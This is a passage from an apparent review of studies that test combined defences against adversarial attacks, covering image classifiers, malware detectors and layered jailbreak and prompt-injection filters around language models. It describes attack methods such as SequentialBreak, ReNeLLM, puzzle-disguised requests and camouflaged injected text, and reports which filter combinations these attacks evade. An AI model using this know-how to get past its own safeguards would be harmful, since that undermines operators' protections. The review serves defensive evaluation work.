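For each image, they looked for the smallest change that worked, without setting a fixed limit on its size. They reported the average size as an ℓ2 distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A larger average means a stronger defence. In most tests, they used 100 random test images and dropped those that the classifier already got wrong.

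The first defence, feature squeezing, makes two simplified copies of each image, one with fewer colour levels and one smoothed by replacing each pixel with the median value of its neighbourhood. Combining the two is sensible because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system classifies the original and both copies, and flags the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on an equal mix of ordinary images and static attacks.

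He et al. fooled the classifier on nearly every image when they attacked the parts, and on every image when they attacked the combination. The table shows how much they had to change the images, on average, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing (2 × 2 pixels) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
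| Full detection system | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the full system took a change 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone, so most of the system's strength came from that one component. Smoothing did very little on MNIST and nothing on CIFAR-10. The detector also scored the altered CIFAR-10 images as less suspicious than the unaltered ones, with an average of 0.168 against 0.225.

The CIFAR-10 column doesn't show that adding smoothing made the defence worse, even though attackers apparently needed a smaller change to beat the full system (0.601) than to beat colour reduction alone (0.945). A misclassified image with a low detection score gets much the same probabilities in all three versions, so it will usually fool the classifier after colour reduction too. Many of the images behind the 0.601 figure would therefore have worked against colour reduction alone, but the attack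 that produced 0.945 failed to find them. He and colleagues say that this attack had no guarantee of success, because it ignored the colour step while searching and relied on coming across images that happened to survive it. The full system was still weak, since the 0.601 attacks worked.

He and colleagues' description of the changes as "very small" is debatable for MNIST. A distance of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white. The defence more than tripled the change the attack needed, and it might have protected many of the digits under a strict perturbation budget. The paper gives averages but not robust accuracy at a fixed budget, so a reader can't tell how many.

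The second defence was an ensemble of specialists. For each of the ten digits, its inventors found the labels that a simple attack most often produced, then trained one specialist to tell those labels apart and another to tell the rest apart. Adding one generalist made 21 classifiers. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a label all output it, the system returns that label. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and the low agreement can be a sign of an attack. The inventors assumed that nobody could fool all the relevant classifiers at once.

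He and colleagues picked a wrong label at random for each digit and added up the objectives of all the classifiers that could output it. This attack produced unanimous agreement on the wrong label for every digit. The average change was 2.50, 81% more than was needed to fool an ordinary classifier. For the 33 digits where the wrong label was one of the common confusions, which the specialists were supposed to be good at, the average was only 1.86.

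For the last test, He and colleagues combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and flagged an image if any of the three did. Gong and colleagues' detector is a second classifier that learns to tell altered images from originals. Metzen and colleagues' detector does the same using measurements from inside the main network. Feinman and colleagues' detector checks whether an image's representation near the end of the network is in a region where normal images are common. He and colleagues first attacked each detector separately on CIFAR-10 and checked how often the altered images also fooled the others.

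| Attack made for | Fools Gong's detector | Fools Metzen's detector | Fools Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The detectors clearly fail together, but how often depends on which detector the attack was made to fool. Feinman's detector nearly always misses attacks made to fool either of the other two, so adding it to the system would stop few of those attacks. At most 18% of the attacks made to fool Feinman's detector can have fooled all three, so a test that used only these attacks would have shown the combination stopping at least 82%.

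When He and colleagues designed an attack against all three detectors together, it needed an average change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the same network with no detectors. According to the paper, this is only slightly more than the strongest single detector requires. The supposed 82% protection reflected the choice of attack.

He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defences does not significantly improve robustness. Their evidence supports this for the three combinations they tested. All three forced attackers to make larger changes, between 1.6 and 3.4 times the original size, but none came close to stopping an informed attacker. None of the combinations included a strong component, so the study does not show what happens when developers add to a defence that already works.

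### Ensembles trained to disagree

Researchers later tried to reduce the overlap by training ensemble members to differ from one another. Tramèr and colleagues included three of these ensembles among the thirteen defences they evaluated, choosing those that appeared strongest. All three were tested on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ limits.

One defence was based on error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. Each class gets a row of ones and zeros, and each classifier in the ensemble learns to predict one position in the row. The system returns the class whose row is closest to the combined predictions, so it can still be right when a few classifiers are wrong. The inventors reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with the larger budget can turn every image grey, so the 40% was evidence that the defence was masking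 gradients, although the inventors took their curve as evidence that it was not. The implementation passed the predictions through a series of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps, accuracy fell below 20%. They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, and accuracy fell below 5%.

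Another ensemble used a training penalty to make its members disagree about which wrong labels were most likely. Its reported accuracy was 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues took it apart in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
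| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

The inventors had tested this ensemble with many attacks, but three of the main ones are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. Several failures with a common cause count as roughly one piece of evidence. The attack that succeeded on the last images works quite differently. It starts from a badly altered image that already fools the system and moves back towards the original.

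The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent against the average. This objective is crude, because an attacker only needs to fool two of the three networks, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. EMPIR's inventors had reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget more than three times as large, which ought to be much harder to withstand.

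In each case, the members differed in some measurable way. They used different codes, ranked the wrong labels differently or had different precision. A small change could still fool enough of them at the same time.

### Defences added to adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up so well on images that it is a natural base for a combined defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations are less robust than adversarial training alone, although many papers claim that combining their defence with adversarial training works better than using either alone.

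The table shows four examples, all on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The figures for the detectors allow a 5% false positive rate.

| Combined with adversarial training | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Over 40% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | Over 40% |
| One detector for each class | 55% | 37% | Higher than 37% |
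| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which signals survive, so the network's output jumps about and its gradient is useless over any distance. Its inventors intended this. Tramèr and colleagues got around it by averaging over 20,000 random changes at each step, which revealed the general direction that the jumps had hidden. The combination ended up with almost no robustness, although adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%.

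This happens because adversarial training is only as good as the attack used during training. If the added defence makes that attack fail, the network trains on weak attacks and learns to resist only those. The same thing had happened in 2018 with thermometer encoding, when a network that combined it with adversarial training was less robust than one that used adversarial training alone.

ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers trained it against an attack that did not average over the random choice of pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 random choices at each step of their attack, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, and they think the weak training attack is probably why it ended below 40%. Without adversarial training, ME-Net's accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. They also attacked this version's classifier without the reconstruction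 step and could not get accuracy below 10%, apparently because training on damaged images had made the network a little more robust. ME-Net's technique therefore had some value alone, but it made adversarial training less effective when developers combined the two.

The defence with one detector for each class is harder to judge. Each detector learns, through adversarial training, to reject altered images from other classes. In one version, the system returns the class whose detector gives the highest score, but refuses the image if that score is low. Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to survive because its design was simple and its inventors had tested it carefully. But the objective in the inventors' test could reward an attack for raising every detector's score together, without changing the answer. An attack with a better objective reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. In another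 version, an ordinary classifier picks the label and that label's detector checks it, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the training also contributed here, since it taught detectors to reject altered images from the wrong classes but not to accept altered images from the right one.

More steps and more random starts lowered these figures by only about another percentage point, so this defence has some real robustness, though less than ordinary adversarial training provides.

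Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the classifier's answers. Under attack, it was 1.4 points more accurate than its base model, but Tramèr and colleagues cut the attack short because it took so much computation, and they thought they could improve it. The two accuracies are therefore best treated as equal. Mixup inference is the only one of the four combinations in the table that didn't fall below adversarial training alone.

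### The case for many weak defences

These ensembles may have been too small, or their members too alike. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue that a defence should combine many weak defences of different types. Each one applies a single transformation to the image, such as rotating, shifting, compressing or denoising it, and passes the result to a classifier trained on images transformed in the same way. The system then combines the outputs by voting or averaging. Meng and colleagues built 72 weak defences for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

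Their argument starts from an observation about static attacks. An attack made for the original classifier often stops working when the image is rotated, say, and a different attack stops working when it is denoised. If the transformations fail on different attacks, the correct label can still win the vote. Meng and colleagues measure diversity as

ψ = min |Sᵢ| − |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_K|

where Sᵢ is the set of examples that weak defence i labels correctly. The value is high when even the worst member gets many examples right but few examples are easy for all of them. They drew random ensembles of 2 to 14 members and found that larger ones tended to be more diverse and more reliable. Against one attack, the error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26% as members were added.

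ATHENA did well against attackers who knew only the original classifier. On one set of attacks, a randomly chosen weak defence made errors on 52.25% of images and an adversarially trained network on 50.4%, while averaging all 22 members lowered the error rate to 34.64%. In a few of the strongest attacks, the best ensemble was 2 to 4 points behind adversarial training or randomised smoothing. These results are good evidence that diversity helps against attacks that weren't designed for the ensemble. They can't show much more, because the sets Sᵢ depend on which attacks the researchers include, and an adaptive attacker produces new attacks.

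In a black-box test, the attacker trained a substitute network on the system's answers and attacked that network. With the larger input changes, the attack carried over to the unprotected classifier about 72% of the time. An ensemble of 12 weak defences reduced this modestly, to about 60%.

Meng and colleagues also ran white-box tests, which matter most here. In one, the attacker knew all 22 members and added small changes aimed at one member after another until the ensemble's vote was wrong or the total change reached a limit, measured as the length of the change divided by the length of the image. With the limit at 0.05, the attack fooled the ensemble on 7.4% of 500 images. At 0.275, it succeeded on 71.8%, and on average 18 of the 22 members were wrong. Each of these images took 34 seconds to make, 170 times as long as an attack on the original classifier, and the changes were heavy enough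 for a person to notice.

This is a weak white-box attack. It used the one-step method from the panda example on one member at a time, so a change made for the tenth member might undo the effect on the first. The stronger attacks in the previous two sections used one objective for all the members together. Meng and colleagues also tried a joint attack, but they averaged it over their own choice of rotations, shifts and noise rather than over the transformations in the ensemble. Even so, it became more successful as the attacker got access to more members, without needing larger changes.

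They count the computing time an attack needs as part of the defence. This might deter someone who needs thousands of altered images, but an attacker who needs only one can easily wait 34 seconds. They also suggest adding a detector, adapted from Feinman's code, which caught 89.8% of white-box attacks on MNIST. However, those attacks were not designed to evade it. He et al. had already found Feinman's detector easy to evade on CIFAR-10, even with attacks made for other detectors.

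Adding more members may help, but the ensemble of specialists already had 21, and He and colleagues made the relevant ones output the same wrong label every time. ATHENA's members differ more than those did, so that result does not settle whether ATHENA would fail the same way. To support the claim for informed attackers, someone would have to run a many-step joint attack through the ensemble's own transformations and compare the result with that of an adversarially trained network at the same budget.

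### Moving targets in malware detection

A moving-target defence keeps several models and changes which one answers, or replaces them from time to time. This is meant to stop an attacker from studying the system. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four such defences on one collection of Windows programs and two of Android apps.

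The detectors represent a program as a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether a feature such as a particular system call is present. An attacker may make only changes that leave the malicious program working. Rashid and Such allowed adding and removing certain features in the Android apps, but only adding features in the Windows programs. They checked these rules on the lists and did not rebuild working programs, so their results indicate what should be possible in practice but don't demonstrate it.

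In the transfer attack, they trained four different types of model to imitate the target, altered each malicious program until at least three of them classified it as harmless, and then tried it on the target. Each attacker could see only the target's verdicts, except in a stronger version where the attacker also had the training data. In the query attack, they copied features from harmless programs into a malicious one until the target accepted it.

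| Black-box attack | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, highest evasion rate | 96.3% | 96.1% | 42.3% |
| Query, average evasion rate | 72% | 90.3% | 69% |

The first row gives the result for the defence that performed worst, and the second averages over all the defences, including some that are not moving targets. The query attack usually needed fewer than 150 queries. Against the transfer attack, most of the defences did no better than a single adversarially trained network. The attackers did not know they were facing a moving target, so an attacker who knew this might do better still.

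Two of the four defences varied little. MTDeep uses game theory to decide how often each model should answer, and in this setting it always chose the same one. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and its answers rarely varied. Morphence replaces its models after a set number of queries, but Rashid and Such estimated that number at about 1,000 by sending the same program thousands of times and noting when the verdict changed. That gives an attacker plenty of queries to finish an attack before the models change.

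StratDef, which uses several types of model and actually varies which one makes the prediction, did better. The black-box transfer attack evaded it less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo, and the black-box query attack evaded it about 20% of the time on DREBIN. Programs that evaded it once did not always do so again. But the query attack worked well against StratDef on AndroZoo, and an attacker who knew which features are common in harmless programs could often evade both StratDef and Morphence. Rashid and Such still consider moving-target defences promising if the models differ enough and the changes do not depend on what users do.

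They also tested veto voting, a fixed ensemble that blocks a program if any of its models classifies it as malware. He and colleagues used the same rule for their three detectors, but it worked much better here. The black-box transfer attack never evaded it on the Windows programs, and the query attack succeeded only about 20% of the time on DREBIN. But these attackers had no access to the models, while He and colleagues' attacker did, and that difference may explain the better result more than the voting rule does. Veto voting also had a much higher false positive rate than most of the other defences, whatever share of the queries were attacks. Rashid and Such judge that rate unsuitable for malware detection, where analysts would have to deal with the many false alarms.

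## Testing layered safeguards around language models

A chatbot's operator can train the model to refuse harmful requests and also filter both its inputs and its outputs. The two filters check different texts, whereas the detectors that He and colleagues combined all examined the same image. There is therefore more reason to hope that the filters will fail on different attacks.

### The case for layers

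Suppose a user disguises a harmful request as a puzzle. The input filter may not flag it, but if the model solves the puzzle and writes dangerous instructions, the output filter can still catch them. To get past both filters, the attacker needs a disguise that the model can decode but the input filter can't, and that also hides the answer. These requirements can conflict because a heavier disguise is harder for the model to decode. The attacker may also have only refusals to learn from.

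Safeguards can be worth having even if they don't stop every attacker. A person who copies an attack prompt from the internet may give up when it fails. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past every filter they tested, still consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

Filters can also complement each other. Luo and Han (2026) tested two input filters in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. The first, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as strings of apparently random characters. Alone, it reduced the success of five attacks by an average of 19.2%, all of it from one attack that uses such strings. The second, a small classifier from Meta called Prompt Guard 2, reduced attack success by an average of 54.0%, mainly by stopping two other attacks completely. Together, the filters achieved a 69.6%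 reduction, compared with the 62.8% expected if they failed independently, because each stopped attacks that the other let through.

### How CASCADE chose its attacks and defences

CASCADE is a procedure for testing combinations of safeguards under the same rules. Luo and Han began with 19 published jailbreaks and 15 defences. In every attack, the attacker may make many separate attempts, but each consists of a single message, and the attacker sees only the reply.

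The researchers sorted the 19 attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of tries, from 5 to 80 per request. They then ran the attacks on 100 harmful requests against six models with no added defences, and picked the most effective from each group. They dropped the group of prompts that tell the model to play a fictional character, because these did worse than plain harmful requests on the two most advanced models, which left five attacks.

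The 15 defences were input filters, output filters and input modifications, which rewrite the user's prompt or add to it. Luo and Han first measured how much each defence, and each combination within a stage, harmed ordinary answers. They kept the four least harmful options of each size, so four of the 15 defences were eliminated before being tested against any attack. This saved a lot of computation, but it could have eliminated a defence that protects very well but harms ordinary answers somewhat more.

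The phrase "19 attacks and 15 defences" describes where the study began. The study's main results for combinations come from running five attacks against the 11 remaining defences on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The researchers chose these models partly because attacks succeed against them so often that the effect of a defence is easy to see.

### What the combinations achieved

The main score is the average relative cut in attack success:

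average cut = (1/k) Σₐ (Sₐ − S′ₐ) / Sₐ

Here k is the number of attacks, Sₐ is the success rate of attack a without the defence, and S′ₐ is its success rate with the defence. Each model's results count equally. A drop in success rate from 80% to 8% counts as a 90% cut, and so does a drop from 10% to 1%. A request counts as broken if any permitted try succeeds.

When security comes first, Luo and Han recommend a combination of six components. Prompt Guard 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard filter the input. A "self-reminder" then adds text telling the model to behave responsibly. Three filters (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner) check the output, and any one of the filters can block the exchange.

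| Defence | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard on the input, the best single defence | 79.9% | −9.6% | Not listed |
| Two input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 seconds |
| Two input and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | +0.48 seconds |
| The six-part combination | 97.4% | −9.2% | +2.16 seconds |

Answer quality is based on how often a language model picks the system's answers over a reference model's. Two other combinations scored slightly higher on security, at 97.9% and 98.2%, but lowered quality by more than 14%.

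These results are good evidence that layering helps against this kind of attack. The best single defence left about 20% of the original successes and the six-part combination left 2.6%, with no greater loss of quality. However, Luo and Han measured security on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 and quality on three other models, so the table doesn't show both for any one system.

Success rates also varied between attacks, which the average does not show. Against the six-part combination, three of the five attacks succeeded on at most 1% of requests. But SequentialBreak, which hides a harmful request inside a longer task, succeeded on 5% to 6%, and ReNeLLM, which uses a second language model to rewrite requests, succeeded on 5% to 7%. An attacker who could use all five attacks on GPT-3.5 would have succeeded on between 7% and 14% of requests, depending on how often different attacks succeeded on the same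 request.

Adding a layer did not always help. With the input and output filters but no self-reminder, ReNeLLM succeeded on 1% of requests. With the self-reminder added, it succeeded on 5% for Vicuna and 7% for GPT-3.5. SequentialBreak's success rate instead fell from 19% to 5% for Vicuna and from 15% to 6% for GPT-3.5. With only 100 requests, some of these differences may be due to chance, but Luo and Han warn that a step that alters the prompt can change how a later filter behaves.

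The recommended combinations were tested on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 harmful requests from another collection. The six-part combination stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini. On Gemini, the reported reduction in attack success was 96.3%, and only SequentialBreak still worked, on 16.5% of requests. Quality changed little, by +1.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and −0.5% on Gemini.

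False positives were a more noticeable drawback. The combination rejected 7.6% of harmless prompts on GPT-5.4-mini and 8.0% on Gemini, while neither model rejected any without it. The 250 prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless requests chosen because they look suspicious, so the rate for everyday users would probably be lower. Luo and Han call many of the rejected prompts extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details.

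The results on newer models also show that a relative reduction can depend on very few requests. On GPT-5.4-mini without defences, the DSN attack succeeded on only four of the 200 requests. The combination of two input and two output filters let one of these four through, a 75% reduction, which lowered the average reduction across all five attacks to 92.3%. If the filters had blocked that one request, the average would have been 97.3%.

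The most important limitation, which Luo and Han acknowledge, is that they chose the attacks by testing them on undefended models, so they may have missed attacks that target particular defences. An attack that is mediocre against an undefended model but good at avoiding filters would not have been among the five selected. They argue that choosing attacks to suit specific defences could look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources. These are fair reasons, but the attacks were still static, so the 97.4% is an upper bound on the protection against an attacker who knows about the filters, much like robust accuracy measured with a generic attack on an image classifier.

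### Do the output filters fail independently?

Alone, Llama Guard cut attack success by 67.0%, WildGuard by 70.8% and GuardReasoner by 67.2%. They therefore left 33.0%, 29.2% and 32.8% of the original successes. If they failed independently, all three together would leave

0.330 × 0.292 × 0.328 ≈ 0.032

or a cut of about 97%. The measured cut was 86.7%, which leaves about four times as many successes.

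Each figure is an average over five very different attacks, so multiplying the averages gives the wrong prediction for the combined filters. A mismatch with that prediction therefore doesn't show that the filters miss the same requests. The table shows the share of each attack's original successes that remained, averaged over Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The fourth column of figures is the product of the three filters' rates, calculated for each attack and model before averaging.

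| Attack | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | All three, if independent | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 5.0% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| DSN | 16.0% | 18.2% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Refusal suppression | 3.8% | 8.0% | 5.4% | Under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| SequentialBreak | 97.0% | 62.5% | 91.5% | 55.4% | 52.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 43.0% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| Average | 33.0% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 12.6% | 13.3% |

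(The attack called "Adaptive" is a published template with that name. Nobody adapted it to these filters.)

If the filters failed independently within each attack, 12.6% of successes would remain, which is close to the measured 13.3%. Most of the gap between 97% and 86.7% therefore comes from SequentialBreak, which is good at getting past all three filters. Multiplying the averages hides this because the filters' good results against the other attacks raise each filter's average. Against an attacker who can choose SequentialBreak, the three output filters together only halve the success rate. Adding a fourth filter, YuFeng-XGuard, raised the average reduction in successes from 86.7% to just 87.6%.

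The last two averages are close partly by coincidence. Together, the filters did worse against DSN and better against ReNeLLM than they would have if they failed independently, and these differences partly cancel out.

Repeated tries also make the filters look more independent than they are. SequentialBreak had 36 tries per request, and different tries might get past different filters, but beating the combination takes a single message that gets past all three. The success rates for a single run, which uses each of the attack's three versions once, are more informative. If the filters were independent, 14% of SequentialBreak's original successes would remain on Vicuna and 21% on GPT-3.5. The actual figures were 26% and 30%. With WildGuard alone, they were 30% and 35%, so the other two filters added little against this attack.

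Filters that read different texts can also miss the same attacks. In the six-part combination, SequentialBreak succeeded against the two input filters on 19% of requests for Vicuna and 21% for GPT-3.5, and against the three output filters on 53% and 51%. If the two stages failed independently, it would succeed against both on about 10% of requests for Vicuna and 11% for GPT-3.5. With both stages in place but no self-reminder, it succeeded on 19% and 15%. Input and output filters do have different information, but that does not guarantee that one will catch an attack the other misses.

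### Combining defences made of prompts

An operator can also combine defences that only change the text given to the model. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested this on models that read financial, legal and general documents. The attacks planted text that imitated the surrounding professional language, so a false conclusion looked like part of the document.

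The defences included paraphrasing, in which a separate model rewrites the document first, and spotlighting, which marks the document as untrusted. The table gives attack success rates, each from 90 trials.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Paraphrasing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 5.6% |

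When spotlighting was added to paraphrasing, one fewer attack succeeded against Haiku, the same number against Llama and two more against Gemini. These differences are far too small to show that the pair works better or worse than paraphrasing alone. The models also completed fewer legitimate tasks with both defences than with paraphrasing alone. Haiku, for example, completed 91.1% instead of 97.2%.

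Pai nevertheless recommends the pair for "maximum reduction". The significance tests compare the pair with no defence, and it does well on all three models, but nearly all of the improvement comes from paraphrasing.

A second pair, spotlighting combined with repeating the task after the document, had lower attack success rates than either defence alone on all three models. Compared with the better of the two, the pair reduced the number of successful attacks out of 90 by two on Haiku, two on Llama and six on Gemini. These results suggest a modest benefit from combining them, but the pair did no better than paraphrasing alone on any model.

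The attacking model read each document before writing the planted text, but did not adapt its attacks to the defences. Pai leaves open whether an attacker could write text that keeps its harmful effect after paraphrasing. Until someone tests that, the low attack success rates under paraphrasing show only that it works well against attacks not designed to survive it.

### Attacks aimed at the whole system

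In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report that generic attacks against a safeguard pipeline had a 0% success rate on a set of severely harmful requests, while an attack built for the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time. The 0% was therefore a poor guide to the pipeline's strength. CASCADE's combinations have different components and might resist tailored attacks better, but its 97.4% also comes from attacks not designed for those combinations.

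Nasr and colleagues tested each of the twelve defences separately. They say their attacks also work "even when multiple guardrails are combined", but they give no figures for stacked filters. The nearest evidence is in their appendix, which covers a simple form of layered safeguards, a trained model with a filter. They tested MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, both alone and with each of several external defences.

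The table compares MetaSecAlign with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. The success rates are for the automated adaptive attack, which could make up to 800 tries per scenario. The medians include only the scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Added defence | Success, ordinary model | Success, trained model | Median tries, ordinary model | Median tries, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
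| PromptGuard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |

In most rows, training the model made little difference to the attack's final success rate. PIGuard gave substantial protection, but about as much to the ordinary model as to the trained one. MELON may be an exception, because the attack's success rate was 11 points lower when the model was also trained. With about 80 scenarios, that difference might be partly chance.

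Layering may have slowed these attacks even where it did little to prevent them. With each added defence, a successful attack on the trained model typically needed two to six times as many tries as one on the ordinary model. An automated attacker can easily make 93 tries if nobody intervenes, but the extra tries would give an operator who watches for repeated suspicious messages more chances to notice the attack.

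PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the trained model completed from 73% to 38%. In tests of the detectors, Nasr and colleagues gave the attack program each detector's confidence score as well as its decision, which is more than many real attackers would see. This made the tests severe for each pair, but they do not show how systems with three or more layers would perform.

### People attacking layered systems

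The best support for layering comes from a chatbot password game run by Pfister and colleagues, in which human attackers could adapt their approach. The study randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three settings: general conversation, summarising text or discussing a fixed topic. In just over five weeks in late 2024, 15,402 people sent nearly 280,000 prompts.

After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order. One blocked messages or replies that contained forbidden text, such as the password itself. Another used a second call to the language model to check the exchange for malicious behaviour. The third gave the chatbot longer, more detailed instructions about what it must not do. The final level combined all three and blocked a reply if either the text filter or the second model call flagged a problem.

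Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten each of the three defences separately, but only 2.9% of them beat the combination in the general setting, 6.3% in summarisation and 6.4% in the fixed-topic setting. The players could see the chatbot's replies and adjust their next attempt, so these low rates are not the result of testing with stored prompts. Combining defences helped much less with the three image detectors in the previous section, where an attack on all three together needed only slightly larger changes than an attack on the strongest.

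The comparison has an important weakness, because the combined level always came last and a player who got tired or bored and left after a few attempts counts as having failed. The random order of the three middle levels makes them comparable with one another, but doesn't remove this problem from the final level. However, the earlier levels had already eliminated the weaker players, which should raise the final level's success rate. That may be why the rate was higher in summarisation and the fixed-topic setting, where players generally solved fewer levels and those who reached the end were probably better.

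Whether a defence succeeds also depends on what the operator needs. One that stops more than 93% of experienced players would be valuable for reducing ordinary misuse, but it would be a bad way to protect a single password, because some players obtained the password in every setting. If 50 such players tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is between 77% and 96%.

Pfister and colleagues also took the last prompt from each session and sent it to all three middle levels. Only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three, and each defence caught some that the others missed. They take this as evidence for combining the defences. It helps explain why the final level was hard, but the overlap among replayed prompts is weak evidence of how the combination would perform against an adaptive attacker.

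The combination could also make the chatbot less useful. The detailed instructions made its answers to harmless prompts shorter and changed their content, even when it did not refuse. Pfister and colleagues found that the best rule for combining the defences was often neither to block when any defence was triggered nor to block only when all were. The best rule depended on how much weight they gave to security and to harmless users.

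They also estimated that, if players were locked out after three blocked prompts, the combined defence would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the individual defences. This supports Lohn's argument that failed attempts give a defender useful warning. However, harmless users who trigger three false alarms would be locked out too. The prompts also came from a game without this rule, and players who knew about the limit might have been more careful. Some real attackers could open another account.

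Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* describes a contest better designed for comparing combined defences with the individual defences they contain. Competitors wrote emails to make an email assistant do something its user had not requested. Each level paired a scenario with one of two language models and one defence. The defences included two kinds of classifier, a language model acting as judge, spotlighting, and all of these together.

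The competitors knew which defences they were facing, so they could adapt to each one. They also earned bonus points for solving levels that few other teams had solved, which gave them a reason to keep working on the hardest levels. The contest ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and 224 teams made 370,724 submissions. The two highest-scoring teams each solved 36 levels.

These totals do not show whether the combination was harder to beat than its best component. Judging that would require success rates by defence, which the announcement does not give, and preferably the number of attempts each team made at each level. Teams could choose which levels to work on, so even those rates would partly reflect where they spent their time. The competitors could not read the assistant's replies, and the overall winner pointed out that a real attacker would first test the attack on their own account.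 Microsoft then ran a second contest with stronger defences, including a blocklist built from successful submissions and paraphrases of them. The blocklist should stop many repeated attacks, but that does not show how well it stops new ones.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a proprietary example of layered safeguards. Their developers tested them mainly through human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system. McKenzie and colleagues accept that red-teaming may be a good guide to attacks of low or medium sophistication, but argue that an exercise with a time limit could severely overestimate security. If nobody finds a reliable attack in such an exercise, that is useful evidence that the system can resist people with similar skills, access and time, but weaker evidence that it can resist a group that keeps trying for months. Testing should still include people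 as well as automated attacks, because the human contestants as a group outperformed the automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

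## Weighing the studies in a review together

Studies of combined defences can give conflicting results. He and colleagues needed only slightly larger changes to beat three image detectors together than to beat the strongest one, whereas fewer than 7% of the experienced players in the chatbot password game beat three defences at once. A reviewer has to combine such results into one judgement, a task called evidence synthesis. Its methods are most developed in medicine. Some of them also suit studies of defences, but others would make weak evidence look strong.

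### Counting votes

Vote counting means comparing the number of studies that favour a treatment with the number that do not. Reviewers often do it without noticing. The phrase "most studies found" is an informal vote count, as McKenzie and Brennan (2024) point out in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviews.

One version, which they call "unacceptable", counts a study in favour only if its result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it. A small study can find the same effect as a large one and still not be significant. Adding studies can make the problem worse. Suppose a treatment works, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of a significant result. The probability that most results are significant is then about 5% with ten studies and about 0.1% with fifty.

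McKenzie and Brennan accept a count based only on the direction of each effect when studies report too little for a better method. The reviewer records whether each study shows benefit or harm, then checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would explain. This can give evidence of some effect, but it can't show how large the effect is, and it gives a study of 50 people the same weight as a study of 5,000.

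### Why an average can mislead

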